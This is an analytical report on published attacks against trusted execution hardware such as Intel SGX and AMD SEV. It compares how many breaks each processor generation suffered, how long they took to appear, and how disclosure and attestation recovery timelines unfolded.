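# Published vulnerabilities in trusted execution hardware: rates, delays and changes across generations

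## Trusted execution hardware and the dates in a flaw's life

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that shields a program and its data from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and the machine's owner. On an ordinary computer, whoever controls the operating system can read everything in memory, so someone who rents a server has to trust the company that runs it and its staff, and is exposed to anyone who breaks into its systems. With a TEE, the renter has to trust only the processor and its manufacturer. The processor keeps other software out of the program's memory and signs a statement about what it is running, which a remote user can check before sending anything secret.

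Researchers have published ways to break this protection since the mid-2010s, and manufacturers have responded with fixes and new designs. Whether newer products appear to hold up better depends partly on what one counts as a flaw and which date one assigns to it.

### What a TEE protects, and from whom

A product's threat model is the manufacturer's statement of which attackers the product should withstand. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a label for survey papers), Schneider, Masti and colleagues (2022) sort possible attackers by what they control. The weakest is an ordinary program on the same machine. A much stronger attacker controls the operating system or the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, and TEEs exist chiefly to defend against this attacker. Others control the start-up firmware, a peripheral device, or the wiring between the processor and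 its memory. The last kind opens the chip itself or tampers with its voltage supply, and Schneider and colleagues found no TEE design that defends against that.

The trusted computing base (TCB) is the hardware, microcode and firmware that must work correctly for the protection to hold. Microcode is low-level processor code that the manufacturer can update after sale. According to *SoK*, a survey of attacks on Software Guard Extensions (SGX) by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, the TCB of SGX, Intel's first TEE, consists of the processor, its microcode and a few small pieces of Intel software. The operating system, the hypervisor and the BIOS (the start-up firmware) are outside it.

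Commercial threat models generally exclude attacks on availability, since the owner of a machine can always switch it off. Most also exclude side channels, which leak information through timing, memory access patterns, power use or other shared resources. Manufacturers also exclude some attackers, often those with physical access to the machine. When a researcher announced in August 2024 that he had extracted root keys from SGX hardware, Intel (2024) replied that the tests involved machines in the testers' physical possession that lacked the latest mitigations. A manufacturer can therefore consider a working attack out of scope.

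### How a server proves what it runs

A remote client cannot see whether a machine has a TEE. Attestation solves this by sending the client a statement, signed by the hardware, that identifies the code running and the chip and firmware version it runs on. *SoK*, a survey of server designs by Li, Yang and colleagues, describes how most TEEs follow much the same attestation procedure.

Suppose a clinic wants a statistics program on a rented SGX server to analyse patient records. The program runs in an enclave, a protected region of memory, and the clinic's software requests proof of the enclave's identity. The processor holds a measurement of the enclave, a cryptographic hash that changes if there is any change to the code and data the program's developer chose to cover. The processor puts the measurement into a report for the quoting enclave, a small program supplied by Intel, which signs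 it with the attestation key, a secret that each SGX processor obtains from Intel. The clinic's software then checks the signature, compares the measurement with the expected value, and checks the chip's security status. If these checks pass, it opens an encrypted channel to the enclave and sends the records.

During attestation, the status check shows whether a machine's known flaws have been repaired. In SGX's original scheme, an Intel server returned TRUSTED for a machine with all known flaws repaired and GROUP_OUT_OF_DATE for one with a known, unrepaired flaw. Intermediate answers meant that the owner had to change a setting (for example, switch off hyper-threading, which lets two programs share one processor core) or that the program needed extra protection of its own. The client decides which answers to accept. Google likewise says in its review of TDX, Intel's newer design, that an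 environment becomes trustworthy only after the customer has attested it and confirmed that it meets the customer's own policy.

Even when it works correctly, attestation covers only the program as first loaded, so the developer is still responsible for bugs in that program. Attestation also depends entirely on the attestation key. Anyone who extracts a key can sign false statements that pass for those of a genuine chip until someone notices and revokes the key. SGX's original signature scheme hid which individual processor had signed, to protect the owner's privacy.

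### The product families

Commercial TEEs differ most visibly in how much software they enclose. Arm's TrustZone, which is widely used in smartphones, reserves a protected zone for sensitive applications. Li and colleagues leave it out of their survey because it lacks the built-in measurement that lets remote users verify what is running. SGX protects all or part of a program, and developers often had to rewrite their software to use it. Later server products protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, so customers can move existing software into it largely unchanged. AMD offers these confidential virtual machines through Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) and its successor SEV-SNP, and Intel offers them through Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). NVIDIA has extended the protection to the graphics processors (GPUs) that run AI models.

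The years below come from Shinde's chronology in *Lessons from a Decade of Confidential Computing*, except the year for SEV-SNP, which is that of AMD's white paper.

| Family | Year | What it encloses | Typical hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm TrustZone | mid-2000s | A zone for sensitive applications | Phones |
| Intel SGX | 2015 | An enclave: a program or part of one | Desktops, laptops, servers |
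| AMD SEV | 2017 | A virtual machine | Servers |
| AMD SEV-SNP | 2020 (design published) | A virtual machine, with added integrity protection | Servers |
| Intel TDX | 2023 | A virtual machine | Servers |
| NVIDIA confidential GPUs | 2023 (H100) | Work on a GPU attached to a confidential virtual machine | Data-centre GPUs |

A year is an imprecise date, and a manufacturer may publish a design, ship chips that contain it and open it to all customers at three different times. For a product only two or three years old, the choice among those dates can considerably affect the results.

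### What counts as a break

Catalogues of attacks mix results of very different severity. Li and colleagues' list has 52 rows covering Intel and AMD products. Of these, 22 are side-channel attacks and one is a technique that only locks up the processor, while others expose the contents of protected memory in bulk. Counting the rows would therefore give little information about any product.

In the mildest grade of result, an attacker infers a secret by observing the protected program's behaviour from outside, and the leakage depends on how the program is written. For instance, an operating system that interferes with an SGX enclave's memory tables can observe which 4-kilobyte block the program touches next. If the program touches different blocks depending on a secret key, the pattern reveals the key. The pattern is useless against constant-time code, which is written so that its path never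 depends on the secret.

More serious flaws let an attacker read or alter protected data, however carefully the program is written. Foreshadow, a 2018 attack, could read enclave memory on the Intel processors of its day. Van Schaik and colleagues point out that SGX lets the operating system move an enclave's memory pages in and out of storage, so an attacker can bring the data within reach without running the program.

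Extracting an attestation key is even more serious, because the damage spreads beyond the attacked machine. Van Schaik and colleagues took the key from a single unpatched Intel processor and ran another company's enclave outside SGX. The company's server accepted the enclave as genuine and sent it secrets. An attacker needs only one vulnerable machine to do this, and can buy one.

From here on, a break means a published demonstration of reading or altering protected data, or obtaining an attestation key, on hardware in use at the time, regardless of what the protected program does. This excludes leakage that depends on the program, because counting it would make the same processor broken for one customer and sound for another, and the tally would grow with the number of programs researchers happened to examine. Developers can also fix such leakage by rewriting the program, whereas only the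 manufacturer can stop an attack like Foreshadow, and a comparison of hardware should count the failures that only the manufacturer can repair.

Constant-time methods exist mainly for cryptographic routines, and van Schaik and colleagues judge that no general tool for other software adequately solves the problem. Many real programs therefore remain open to leakage that the rule ignores, so a count of breaks understates the danger to ordinary software. Li and colleagues regard side channels as a real threat even though manufacturers exclude them.

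Some attacks fall on the boundary between a side channel and a break. CacheQuote, from 2018, used an ordinary cache side channel to spy on Intel's own quoting enclave and recovered a long-term secret of the attestation protocol. Attacks are classified here by their result, so a side channel that yields a usable attestation key is a break.

### The dated events in a flaw's life

The timeline starts with the product's release. Researchers who find a flaw usually report it privately to the manufacturer and keep it secret while the manufacturer prepares a fix. Public disclosure follows, and the manufacturer issues the fix, typically new microcode, at about that time or later.

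A fix protects a machine only after its owner installs it. SGX's design assumes that the operating system may be hostile, so it cannot rely on the operating system to deliver updates. Intel has therefore passed its microcode to computer and motherboard makers, who include it in BIOS updates for owners to install. Updating has become somewhat easier for servers. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* now marks some fixes as loadable on a running machine, though others still require a new BIOS.

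Remote clients cannot tell repaired machines from unrepaired ones until the manufacturer carries out a TCB recovery, which defines a new security level that includes the fix and lets attestation distinguish the machines that have reached it. Intel recommends a grace period, because an immediate "out of date" result could cut off a large share of a service's users. Under Intel's current rules, clients that request the new reference data can use it from the day of disclosure, and everyone else receives it twelve months later. For Intel's twentieth TCB recovery, those dates were 12 August 2025 and 12 August 2026.

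The last date is the end of support, after which Intel stops providing updates to the broad market, though it may sell extended servicing. From the next TCB recovery onward, the attestation data for unsupported chips can include a notice that support has ended. Intel also warns that it may not evaluate these processors for later flaws, so an old machine can be vulnerable without any advisory to confirm it.

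ÆPIC Leak, a flaw in most Intel desktop and laptop processors of the 10th to 12th generations, shows how far apart these dates can fall. On the affected chips, software with administrator rights could read stale data from the processor's cache through the interrupt controller's registers. In *ÆPIC Leak*, Borrello, Kogler and colleagues (2022) compare the flaw to a program reading uninitialized memory. The attack required administrator rights, so it posed little risk to most systems, but SGX is meant to protect enclaves even from an administrator. The flaw exposed enclave memory and, through it, the attestation key, so it counts as a break on both grounds.

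The discoverers reported the flaw to Intel on 5 December 2021, according to the timeline on *How Stuff Gets eXposed* (SGX.Fail), the website accompanying the survey by van Schaik and colleagues. It became public 247 days later, on 9 August 2022. Intel released new microcode and an updated developer kit, but two months after disclosure its attestation service still returned TRUSTED for affected machines, whether or not they had the fix. Intel had planned the TCB recovery for 7 March 2023 at the latest. It moved the date up to 29 November 2022 only after van Schaik and colleagues reported that they could use the flaw to decrypt a live blockchain's private transactions. Some popular servers and desktops still had to wait until January 2023.

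### Four measures

The rate is the number of new breaks per year in a product family, dated by public disclosure. It depends on how much researchers study the hardware as well as on the hardware's quality, so a family that few people study will look safer than it is. According to Shinde, Google Scholar results for "trusted execution" rose from 400 in 2010 to several thousand by 2022. Papers and flaws need separate counts because several teams often find the same weakness at once. Van Schaik and colleagues, for example, group RIDL, ZombieLoad and Fallout as a single class of attack.

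The first-break delay is the time from a product's general release to its first published break. A short delay may mean that the design is weak, or that researchers already had tools from an earlier product. This measure is also the most sensitive to the choice of release date.

An inherited flaw is one that a new generation carries over from an earlier one. In the survey by van Schaik and colleagues, MMIO Stale Data, which became public in 2022, affected all eight Intel processor designs compared, the oldest from 2015. It had therefore persisted through seven years of redesigns. ÆPIC Leak, which became public the same year, affected only the two newest designs, so it was introduced in a redesign.

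The exposure window runs from public disclosure until attestation rejects machines still vulnerable to the flaw. For ÆPIC Leak it lasted 112 days on the first platforms to recover, and Intel originally planned for 210. The window excludes the 247 days of private reporting before disclosure, although someone else may have found the flaw in that time. Under Intel's current rules, a client that requests the early data can reject unrepaired machines from the day of disclosure, while one that keeps the default continues to accept them for a year.

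## Intel SGX on desktop and laptop processors

Intel first built SGX into its sixth-generation Core processors, code-named Skylake, in 2015. The security blog Unmitigated Risk describes SGX as designed for the desktop, where it was mainly used for digital rights management (DRM), the enforcement of copying rules on films and other media. The enclave held the keys to a film and had to keep them from the PC's owner. Adoption beyond DRM stayed limited, partly because early enclaves had only 128 megabytes of memory.

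Intel included SGX in consumer chips through the tenth Core generation and then dropped it. During those years, Intel released a new processor generation almost every year and researchers kept publishing attacks, so there is enough data to compare one generation with the next. In this section, a generation is a processor design with its own code name, such as Skylake or Ice Lake.

### Leaks that depended on the program

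The earliest published vulnerabilities were side channels, which exist because an enclave shares caches, branch predictors and other parts of the processor with untrusted software. By 2017, according to Unmitigated Risk's timeline, researchers were timing cache use to spy on enclaves.

The memory-table method only distinguishes 4-kilobyte blocks of memory. Later, cache attacks narrowed this to 64 bytes, and an attack on the way the processor orders memory operations narrowed it to 4 bytes. Other teams used interrupts to pause an enclave after each instruction and take a measurement. CopyCat built on that method by counting instructions, and recovered a signing key from a single recorded run.

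To save time, a processor predicts which instructions will come next and starts running them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but the work leaves traces in the cache. Another group of attacks, called transient-execution attacks, uses these traces. SgxPectre manipulates the processor's predictions while it runs an enclave, and Load Value Injection feeds false values to instructions that the processor will later discard. Both attacks need a suitable sequence of instructions in the enclave's own code, and developers can block them with a compiler that inserts barriers.

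Van Schaik and colleagues list 29 kinds of attack on SGX. Seventeen work through the enclave's code, either in the ways just described or through ordinary programming bugs, and do not count as breaks here. Fixing the other 12 requires a change from Intel.

### From Foreshadow to Downfall

Foreshadow, published in 2018, is the oldest of those 12. In this transient-execution attack, instructions that the processor will later discard can briefly use data from its cache, including enclave data. The attacker could also obtain Intel's attestation keys and the contents of the processor's registers, which SGX writes to memory whenever something interrupts the enclave. Intel changed its microcode to clear the cache when the processor leaves an enclave, and owners also had to switch off hyper-threading.

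Three more breaks followed in 2019. One, known only by its Intel advisory number, SA-00219, was an access-control flaw. It let the processor's built-in graphics unit read the first 8 bytes of every 64-byte line of cached enclave memory.

Microarchitectural Data Sampling (MDS) attacks, which include RIDL, ZombieLoad and Fallout, use transient execution to leak data from small buffers that hold data in transit inside the processor. A basic MDS attack collects whatever data happens to pass through these buffers. Researchers could target data more precisely by combining MDS with the methods for pausing an enclave at a chosen instruction.

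Plundervolt and V0LTpwn, also from 2019, are fault attacks. Intel had let the operating system control the processor's voltage, and at the wrong voltage the processor makes errors. Plundervolt induced errors in an enclave's encryption and recovered the key from the faulty results. Intel responded by disabling software access to the voltage controls.

The three breaks of 2020 used quite different methods. CacheOut extends data sampling by moving data from the cache into the leaky buffers, which again lets the attacker choose what to read, much as with Foreshadow. CrossTalk samples data from a buffer that all the processor's cores share, so it works even when the attacker's program and the enclave run on different cores, and switching off hyper-threading does not stop it. Researchers used CrossTalk to sample the random numbers an enclave was using and derive its private signing key.

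Platypus is a power side-channel attack that extracted encryption keys from enclaves using readings from Intel processors' built-in power meter, which software could access. It is a borderline case of a break because it infers secrets from outside. It counts here because it extracted keys from the processor's own encryption instructions, which do not branch on the key, and because Intel itself remedied it by restricting the meter.

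MMIO Stale Data, from 2022, is another data-sampling flaw. It involves how the processor communicates with devices (memory-mapped input/output), and, like CrossTalk, it could expose the keys that enclaves use to encrypt data they save to disk. ÆPIC Leak, from the same year, is an architectural flaw, meaning that the processor returned stale data directly in response to a read, so an attacker did not need discarded instructions or timing measurements. It exposed three quarters of every other cache line.

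Downfall (2023) is a transient-execution attack that samples the processor's vector registers. These registers hold several numbers to be processed at once, and the built-in encryption instructions commonly use them too, so the leaked data can include keys.

Most of these flaws involve data left in a part of the processor that enclaves share with other software. Van Schaik and colleagues point out that Sanctum, an academic enclave design, was meant to flush and partition shared resources from the start. Intel did not adopt this approach for SGX and instead issued microcode for each leak as it was discovered.

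### The attacks by processor generation

The table below is adapted from a comparison by van Schaik and colleagues. A dot means that the attack affected that generation. The release years under the generation names are also theirs, and the totals in the last row are calculated from their entries.

| Attack | Public | Skylake (2015) | Kaby Lake (2016) | Coffee Lake (2017) | Coffee Lake Refresh (2018) | Whiskey Lake (2019) | Comet Lake (2020) | Ice Lake (2021) | Rocket Lake (2021) |
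|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow | 2018 | ● | ● | ● | – | – | – | – | – |
| SA-00219 | 2019 | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | – | – | – |
| MDS | 2019 | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | – | – | – |
| Plundervolt / V0LTpwn | 2019 | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | – |
| CacheOut | 2020 | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | – | – | – |
| CrossTalk | 2020 | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | – | – |
| Platypus | 2020 | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | – |
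| MMIO Stale Data | 2022 | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| ÆPIC Leak | 2022 | – | – | – | – | – | – | ● | ● |
| Downfall | 2023 | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| **Total (arithmetic)** | | **9** | **9** | **9** | **8** | **8** | **5** | **5** | **3** |

The totals leave out two attacks that van Schaik and colleagues mark as outside SGX's threat model. VoltPillager, from 2021, tampers with the voltage from outside the processor. The other, described in a pair of results from 2022, infers keys from changes in the processor's clock frequency. The survey doesn't list either attack by generation, so they can't be assigned to particular columns.

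The totals also depend on how the survey groups attacks. MDS has one row although it covers several papers. For Coffee Lake Refresh and Whiskey Lake, the survey qualifies the MDS entry and names two variants, Vector Register Sampling and TSX Asynchronous Abort. Excluding Platypus as a side channel would lower the total by one for every generation except Rocket Lake, but the order of the generations would stay much the same.

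### Fewer breaks in total, but no lower rate

The fall from nine breaks to three in the last row of the table is not evidence of steady improvement, because Rocket Lake had been on sale for much less time than Skylake when the table ends in 2023. Skylake had nine breaks in about eight years, or 1.1 a year, and Rocket Lake had three in about two years, or 1.5 a year.

The next table repeats this calculation for every generation, using 2019 for Ice Lake instead of the 2021 given by Van Schaik and colleagues. Their example chip, the Core i7-1065G7, is a laptop processor that went on sale on 1 August 2019, according to WikiChip's *Core i7-1065G7*. Intel gives the third quarter of 2019 as the launch date of a sister chip, the i7-1060G7. The year 2021 fits the server version of Ice Lake better. The table's figures are rough because they are calculated from whole calendar years.

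| Generation | On sale | First break public | Delay in years | Breaks per year to 2023 | Breaks public 2018–2020 | Breaks public 2022–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skylake | 2015 | 2018 | 3 | 1.1 | 7 | 2 |
| Kaby Lake | 2016 | 2018 | 2 | 1.3 | 7 | 2 |
| Coffee Lake | 2017 | 2018 | 1 | 1.5 | 7 | 2 |
| Coffee Lake Refresh | 2018 | 2019 | 1 | 1.6 | 6 | 2 |
| Whiskey Lake | 2019 | 2019 | 0 | 2.0 | 6 | 2 |
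| Comet Lake | 2020 | 2019 | none (public before release) | 1.7 | 3 | 2 |
| Ice Lake | 2019 | 2019 | 0 | 1.3 | 2 | 3 |
| Rocket Lake | 2021 | 2022 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 |

A 2021 release date would give Ice Lake 2.5 breaks a year, the highest rate of all and twice the corrected rate. It would also put the first break two years before the release.

The delay to the first break fell from three years to one or none, but this does not suggest that Intel's chips became easier to break. The same attack, Foreshadow, first broke the chips in the first three rows, Skylake, Kaby Lake and Coffee Lake, in 2018. All three had contained the flaw since they went on sale. Their delays differ only because Skylake was three years old when researchers published the attack, Kaby Lake two and Coffee Lake one.

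Spectre and Meltdown, the first transient-execution attacks, became public in January 2018, and researchers then applied the idea to one part of the processor after another. Seven of the ten flaws in the table date from 2018 to 2020. Skylake had no entries in its first three years and nine in the next five, although its design had not changed. When a chip came out after 2018, researchers already had the methods, and usually the software, to test it immediately. Whiskey Lake had three breaks in its release year, and Plundervolt was already public when Comet Lake went on sale.

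The delay therefore mostly reflects when researchers discovered a class of flaw, and it is a poor measure of a particular chip's quality. The yearly rate is similarly flawed because it depends on how much of a chip's life fell in the busy years after 2018. The eight generations are also not independent samples. Kaby Lake through Comet Lake all used revised versions of the Skylake core, so one discovery could easily add a break to six columns at once.

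Comparing all eight generations over the same period is fairer. All of them were on sale by the end of 2021, and researchers published three of the ten flaws in 2022 and 2023. All three affected the two newest designs, Ice Lake and Rocket Lake, while only two affected the six older ones. The difference comes entirely from one flaw, ÆPIC Leak.

### What the redesigns removed and what they added

Far fewer of the already known flaws affected the newer designs, so Intel evidently could remove a flaw from later designs once it had been found. Of the seven flaws public by the end of 2020, three affected Comet Lake, two affected Ice Lake, and none affected Rocket Lake, which came out in 2021. Foreshadow was gone from Coffee Lake Refresh, released in the year the attack became public, and from all later designs. SA-00219, MDS and CacheOut were gone from Comet Lake onwards.

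This protection was sometimes short-lived. Coffee Lake Refresh and Whiskey Lake were not vulnerable to Foreshadow, but in 2020 CacheOut gave attackers a similar ability to read chosen enclave data on both. Van Schaik and colleagues observe that platforms unaffected by one attack tend to end up with much the same mitigations as affected ones, because new, similar flaws are discovered later.

Redesigns did not remove flaws that nobody outside Intel had yet reported. Downfall affected every generation in the table, so it had persisted through each revision since Skylake and gone unpublished for eight years. Downfall and MMIO Stale Data are both inherited flaws.

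ÆPIC Leak followed the opposite pattern, affecting only Ice Lake and Rocket Lake. According to CRN's *Intel Axes 11th-Gen Core Desktop Chips, Last Line Of 14nm CPUs*, Rocket Lake's core is the one from Intel's 2019 Ice Lake laptop chips, adapted to an older manufacturing process. Intel most likely introduced the flaw once, in the new core, and carried it over to Rocket Lake. Comet Lake reached the market after the first Ice Lake laptops but was unaffected because it still used the old core.

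On this evidence, a redesign removes known flaws, keeps unknown ones in the parts it reuses, and can add new ones in the parts it changes. None of Rocket Lake's three flaws was previously known. MMIO Stale Data and Downfall were carried over in reused parts, and ÆPIC Leak came with the new core. It is hard to say whether three is a low number for a design of its age, since the table stops only two years after its release.

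### Removal from consumer chips

The Rocket Lake column in the table represents a processor for small servers, the Xeon E-2334, which van Schaik and colleagues use as their example. Desktop Core processors of the same generation have no SGX, as Intel's customer support confirmed to a forum user. The tenth Core generation was therefore the last consumer generation with SGX. It includes Comet Lake and the Ice Lake laptop chips, each of which has five breaks in the table.

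Intel states that it deprecated SGX from the eleventh Core generation onwards. gHacks' *Intel's dropping of SGX prevents Ultra HD Blu-Ray playback on PCs* found the same notice in the datasheets for eleventh- and twelfth-generation desktop chips. The most visible consequence for ordinary users was that new PCs could no longer play 4K Blu-ray discs, whose copy protection requires SGX.

The available evidence suggests that Intel removed SGX from desktop and laptop processors because of weak demand, not because of the breaks. Unmitigated Risk argues that desktop DRM alone could not sustain the technology. SGX continued on servers, where Intel announced in October 2026 that the coming Diamond Rapids generation would be the last to have it. Intel did not cite security as a reason for that decision either, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*.

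Intel no longer includes SGX in new consumer chips, but older chips that have it are still in use. Playing a 4K Blu-ray disc on a PC still requires a processor from the sixth to the tenth generation. Some of these machines will never receive certain fixes. For Downfall, van Schaik and colleagues give a date for new microcode on seven of the eight generations. For the remaining one, Skylake, they record only that the product had reached its end of life.

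### The Gemini Lake root key

The most serious recent report concerns Gemini Lake, a family of low-cost Pentium Silver and Celeron chips that the survey's table omits. Like other SGX processors, these chips keep their most basic secrets in fuses, which the manufacturer sets permanently. Two of these secrets matter most for SGX. The chip's attestation credentials derive from the Root Provisioning Key, and the keys that enclaves use to encrypt stored data derive from the Root Sealing Key.

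In August 2024, Mark Ermolov of the security company Positive Technologies announced that he had extracted both SGX root keys from a Gemini Lake chip. The keys were still encrypted, and Mithril Security, a confidential computing company, judged in *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?* that attackers could not use them. It credited SGX's defence in depth and concluded that no remedial action was needed.

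Ermolov's work relied on access to a debugging mode that Intel normally opens only to hardware developers under contract (heise online, *Intel encryption technology SGX*). In March 2025 Positive Technologies published a report on another layer of the protection, the key that encrypts the contents of the fuses. Intel replied in *Fuse Encryption Key* (2025) that its analysis had not changed and that the vulnerabilities involved had become known between 2017 and 2021.

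On 31 March 2026 Ermolov claimed to have obtained the Global Wrapping Key of a Gemini Lake machine, according to Intel's reply of 8 April (Intel, 2026). Intel explains that this key decrypts the chip's device-specific SGX key. If the claim is correct, the encryption that had made the 2024 result harmless lasted 19 months after the underlying keys were exposed.

Intel did not dispute the extraction. It argued that the work extended research it had already addressed, and repeated its 2024 objection about physical access and missing mitigations. The machines also lacked a write protection that their manufacturers should have enabled before shipping. Only Gemini Lake and its successor, Gemini Lake Refresh, are affected, and TDX is not.

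Intel (2022) gives the technical description in an advisory that it revised on the same day in April 2026. The company classifies the flaw as the use of a default cryptographic key in the hardware, which suggests that many chips share one wrapping key. It rates the severity as medium, 5.8 out of 10, because an attacker needs physical access, administrator rights and specialist knowledge. Intel will not provide additional mitigations, and advises manufacturers to configure systems correctly and owners to prevent unauthorised physical access.

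That advice helps a company protect its own computers from thieves. It helps a remote client of SGX much less, because the client's adversary may be the owner of the machine. An owner already has physical access and administrator rights, and needs only one badly configured machine.

The extraction is a break under the definition used here if it yields a usable attestation key. Each row of the table is backed by a full paper, but the public evidence for this extraction is Ermolov's post and Intel's acknowledgement of it, so the extraction is best treated as a reported break.

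Gemini Lake is old, and one of the two affected versions has left Intel's standard servicing period. The remaining risk depends on how the chips were used and who still trusts them. Enclaves on these machines may have saved encrypted data to disk, and someone who obtains both the machine and its root keys could decrypt those files years later. CyberMaterial's *Intel Faces SGX Vulnerability Concerns*, reporting on the 2024 extraction, cites the cryptographer Pratyush Ranjan Tiwari, who warned that access to the Root Provisioning Key could let an attacker decrypt sealed data and forge attestation reports. The same article notes that the chips remain common in embedded systems (computers built into other equipment), which owners replace less often than PCs.

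Forged attestations remain a danger as long as any service accepts these chips. Intel says in a forum notice that it has made "informational changes" to its attestation service for the older version, so that the data now refer to the advisory. This wording suggests that clients receive a warning and must decide for themselves whether to reject the machine. Unmitigated Risk calls the flaw unpatchable because the key material is fixed in hardware. If so, no TCB recovery could restore trust in the chips.

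Old attacks have remained useful in this way before. Van Schaik and colleagues used Foreshadow to extract an attestation key from an unpatched Skylake laptop processor years after that attack was published. They then received Blu-ray keys meant for the player program PowerDVD. Secrets that have already leaked cannot be made private again. After the same researchers attacked the Secret Network blockchain, its operators could protect future transactions but could no longer guarantee the privacy of past ones.

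## Three generations of AMD encrypted virtual machines

In this section, a generation means a version of AMD's protection for virtual machines: Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), SEV-ES ("Encrypted State") or SEV-SNP ("Secure Nested Paging"). AMD redesigned this protection twice, whereas Intel kept SGX's design much the same across generations of Core processors. AMD's EPYC server chips use processor designs with their own names: Zen 1 (code-named Naples), Zen 2 (Rome), Zen 3 (Milan), Zen 4 (chiefly Genoa) and Zen 5 (Turin).

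In all three versions, the hypervisor still manages a virtual machine whose data it must not read. It allocates memory, decides when the virtual machine runs and delivers interrupts, the signals that make a processor stop and handle something else. Most of the attacks below abuse privileges like these.

### SEV and the registers it left unencrypted

SEV arrived with Naples in June 2017. It encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor cannot read. But a running program keeps its working data in registers, which are small storage slots inside the processor. Under SEV, the processor saves the registers' contents unencrypted whenever the hypervisor interrupts the virtual machine.

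Hetzelt and Buhren pointed this out in December 2016, working from AMD's published design six months before the chips went on sale. Their analysis is not a break as defined here, because no hardware was yet in use. In May 2018 Morbitzer and colleagues attacked a real SEV server with SEVered, which abuses the hypervisor's control over memory layout. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) reports that SEVered extracted the virtual machine's full encrypted memory. The first-break delay was therefore 11 months at most.

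*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes a separate weakness in SEV's attestation. Each chip signed its attestation reports with one fixed key. An attacker could install old, flawed firmware on the secure processor (a small on-chip Arm processor that manages SEV), run code there and extract the key. Because the key never changed, the attacker could then forge reports for any firmware version, and installing newer firmware did not prevent this.

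### SEV-ES and the memory the host could rearrange

SEV-ES encrypts the registers whenever a virtual machine stops running. AMD published the design in February 2017, two months after Hetzelt and Buhren's paper, so the company had probably begun the work before outsiders raised the problem. Schlüter and Shinde judge in *RMPocalypse* (2025) that register encryption eliminated the attacks it was meant to stop.

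SEV-ES added no protection for memory. The hypervisor keeps the tables that translate a virtual machine's addresses into locations in physical memory, and it could change them without the virtual machine noticing. Schlüter and Shinde give the example of a virtual machine that calls a function to check a password. The hypervisor cannot read the encrypted page that holds the function, but it can point the function's address at another encrypted page from the same machine, whose code always returns the value for success.

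SEV-ES inherited the flaw, but it has no single release date from which to measure the delay. Shen and Qin place SEV and SEV-ES together in the Naples and Rome generations, which went on sale in 2017 and 2019. The delay is 11 months if measured from Naples, the same as for SEV, and zero if measured from Rome, because the remapping method was already public by then.

In an advisory on a later power-measurement attack, AMD says that a fully malicious hypervisor is outside the SEV-ES threat model. On that view, remapping was a limit of the product, not a defect that AMD needed to fix. This report's definition of a vulnerability still includes it, because it exposed data that customers had paid to keep from the host.

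### SEV-SNP and the table that guards memory

AMD published the SEV-SNP design in January 2020 and first sold it in its Milan processors in March 2021. Its main addition is the reverse map table, which records the owner of each 4-kilobyte page of physical memory and the page's place in the owner's address space. If the hypervisor swaps two pages, the processor detects the mismatch with the table and blocks the access. The table also stops the hypervisor from writing to a virtual machine's pages.

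Each entry takes 16 bytes, so a server with 4 tebibytes of memory needs a table of 16 gibibytes. Because that is far too large to keep on the chip, AMD stores the table in ordinary memory and uses the table's own entries to mark its pages as off limits. This protection works only once the table exists, so the secure processor has to set up the table while other safeguards keep the hypervisor out.

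SEV-SNP also replaced the fixed attestation key with a separate key for each firmware version. The chip derives each key by repeatedly hashing a secret root value, with more rounds for older versions. The hash cannot be reversed, so old firmware cannot compute a newer version's key. The scheme depends on keeping the root value secret, and Shen and Qin extracted it from Milan chips in 2026 using only software.

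*StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) reviews the older work and finds that the SEV-SNP redesign stopped most attacks of the kind it was meant to prevent, which relied on remapping memory or on making the system encrypt or decrypt data for the attacker.

| Version | On sale | What it added | First break | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEV | June 2017 (Naples) | Encrypted memory | SEVered, May 2018 | 11 months at most |
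| SEV-ES | 2017 (Naples) to 2019 (Rome) | Encrypted registers | Remapping, public since May 2018 | 0 to 11 months |
| SEV-SNP | March 2021 (Milan) | Reverse map table, versioned attestation key | CacheWarp, November 2023 | 32 months |

The 32-month delay for SEV-SNP depends on which attacks are counted. CipherLeaks, published in August 2021, recovered keys from constant-time cryptography by watching how encrypted data changed. Zhang and colleagues class it as an attack that a guest (the protected virtual machine) can counter in its own software, so it narrowly falls outside the definition. Including it would cut the delay to five months. Shen and Qin mention physical attacks that disturb the secure processor's voltage or clock to load unauthorised firmware. One of these, also from August 2021, gained access to the attestation keys of Milan chips, but AMD's threat model excludes physical access.

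In 2022, about a year after Milan went on sale, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown security flaws, worked with AMD on an unusually thorough review of SEV-SNP. The reviewers suggested that an attacker who could write to protected management data might switch a running virtual machine into debug mode, in which the secure processor decrypts the machine's memory on request. The reverse map table prevented this at the time. Four years later, Schlüter and colleagues found a way past the table and carried out the attack, crediting the review with the idea.

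### What replaced the old attacks

| Public | Attack | Class | Chips affected | Fix | Counts as a break? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 onwards | Ciphertext side channels | Host watches encrypted memory for repeated values | SEV-SNP chips | Guest software; ciphertext hiding on newer chips | No, depends on the program |
| November 2023 | CacheWarp | Host undoes the guest's recent writes | Zen 3; not Zen 4 | Microcode | Yes |
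| 2024 | Heckler and WeSee | Host sends malicious interrupts | SEV-SNP guests; Heckler also affects Intel TDX | Mitigated | Borderline |
| 2025 | Heracles | Host moves encrypted pages to test guesses about their contents | SEV-SNP chips | Guest software | No, depends on the program |
| October 2025 | RMPocalypse | Host corrupts the reverse map table during set-up | Zen 3, 4 and 5 | Firmware | Yes |
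| January 2026 | StackWarp | Host shifts a register inside the running guest | Zen 1 to Zen 5 (AMD lists only Zen 3 to 5) | Microcode | Yes |
| April 2026 | Fabricked | Host misroutes the secure processor's writes during set-up | Zen 5 confirmed; AMD also lists fixes for Zen 3 and 4 | Firmware | Yes |

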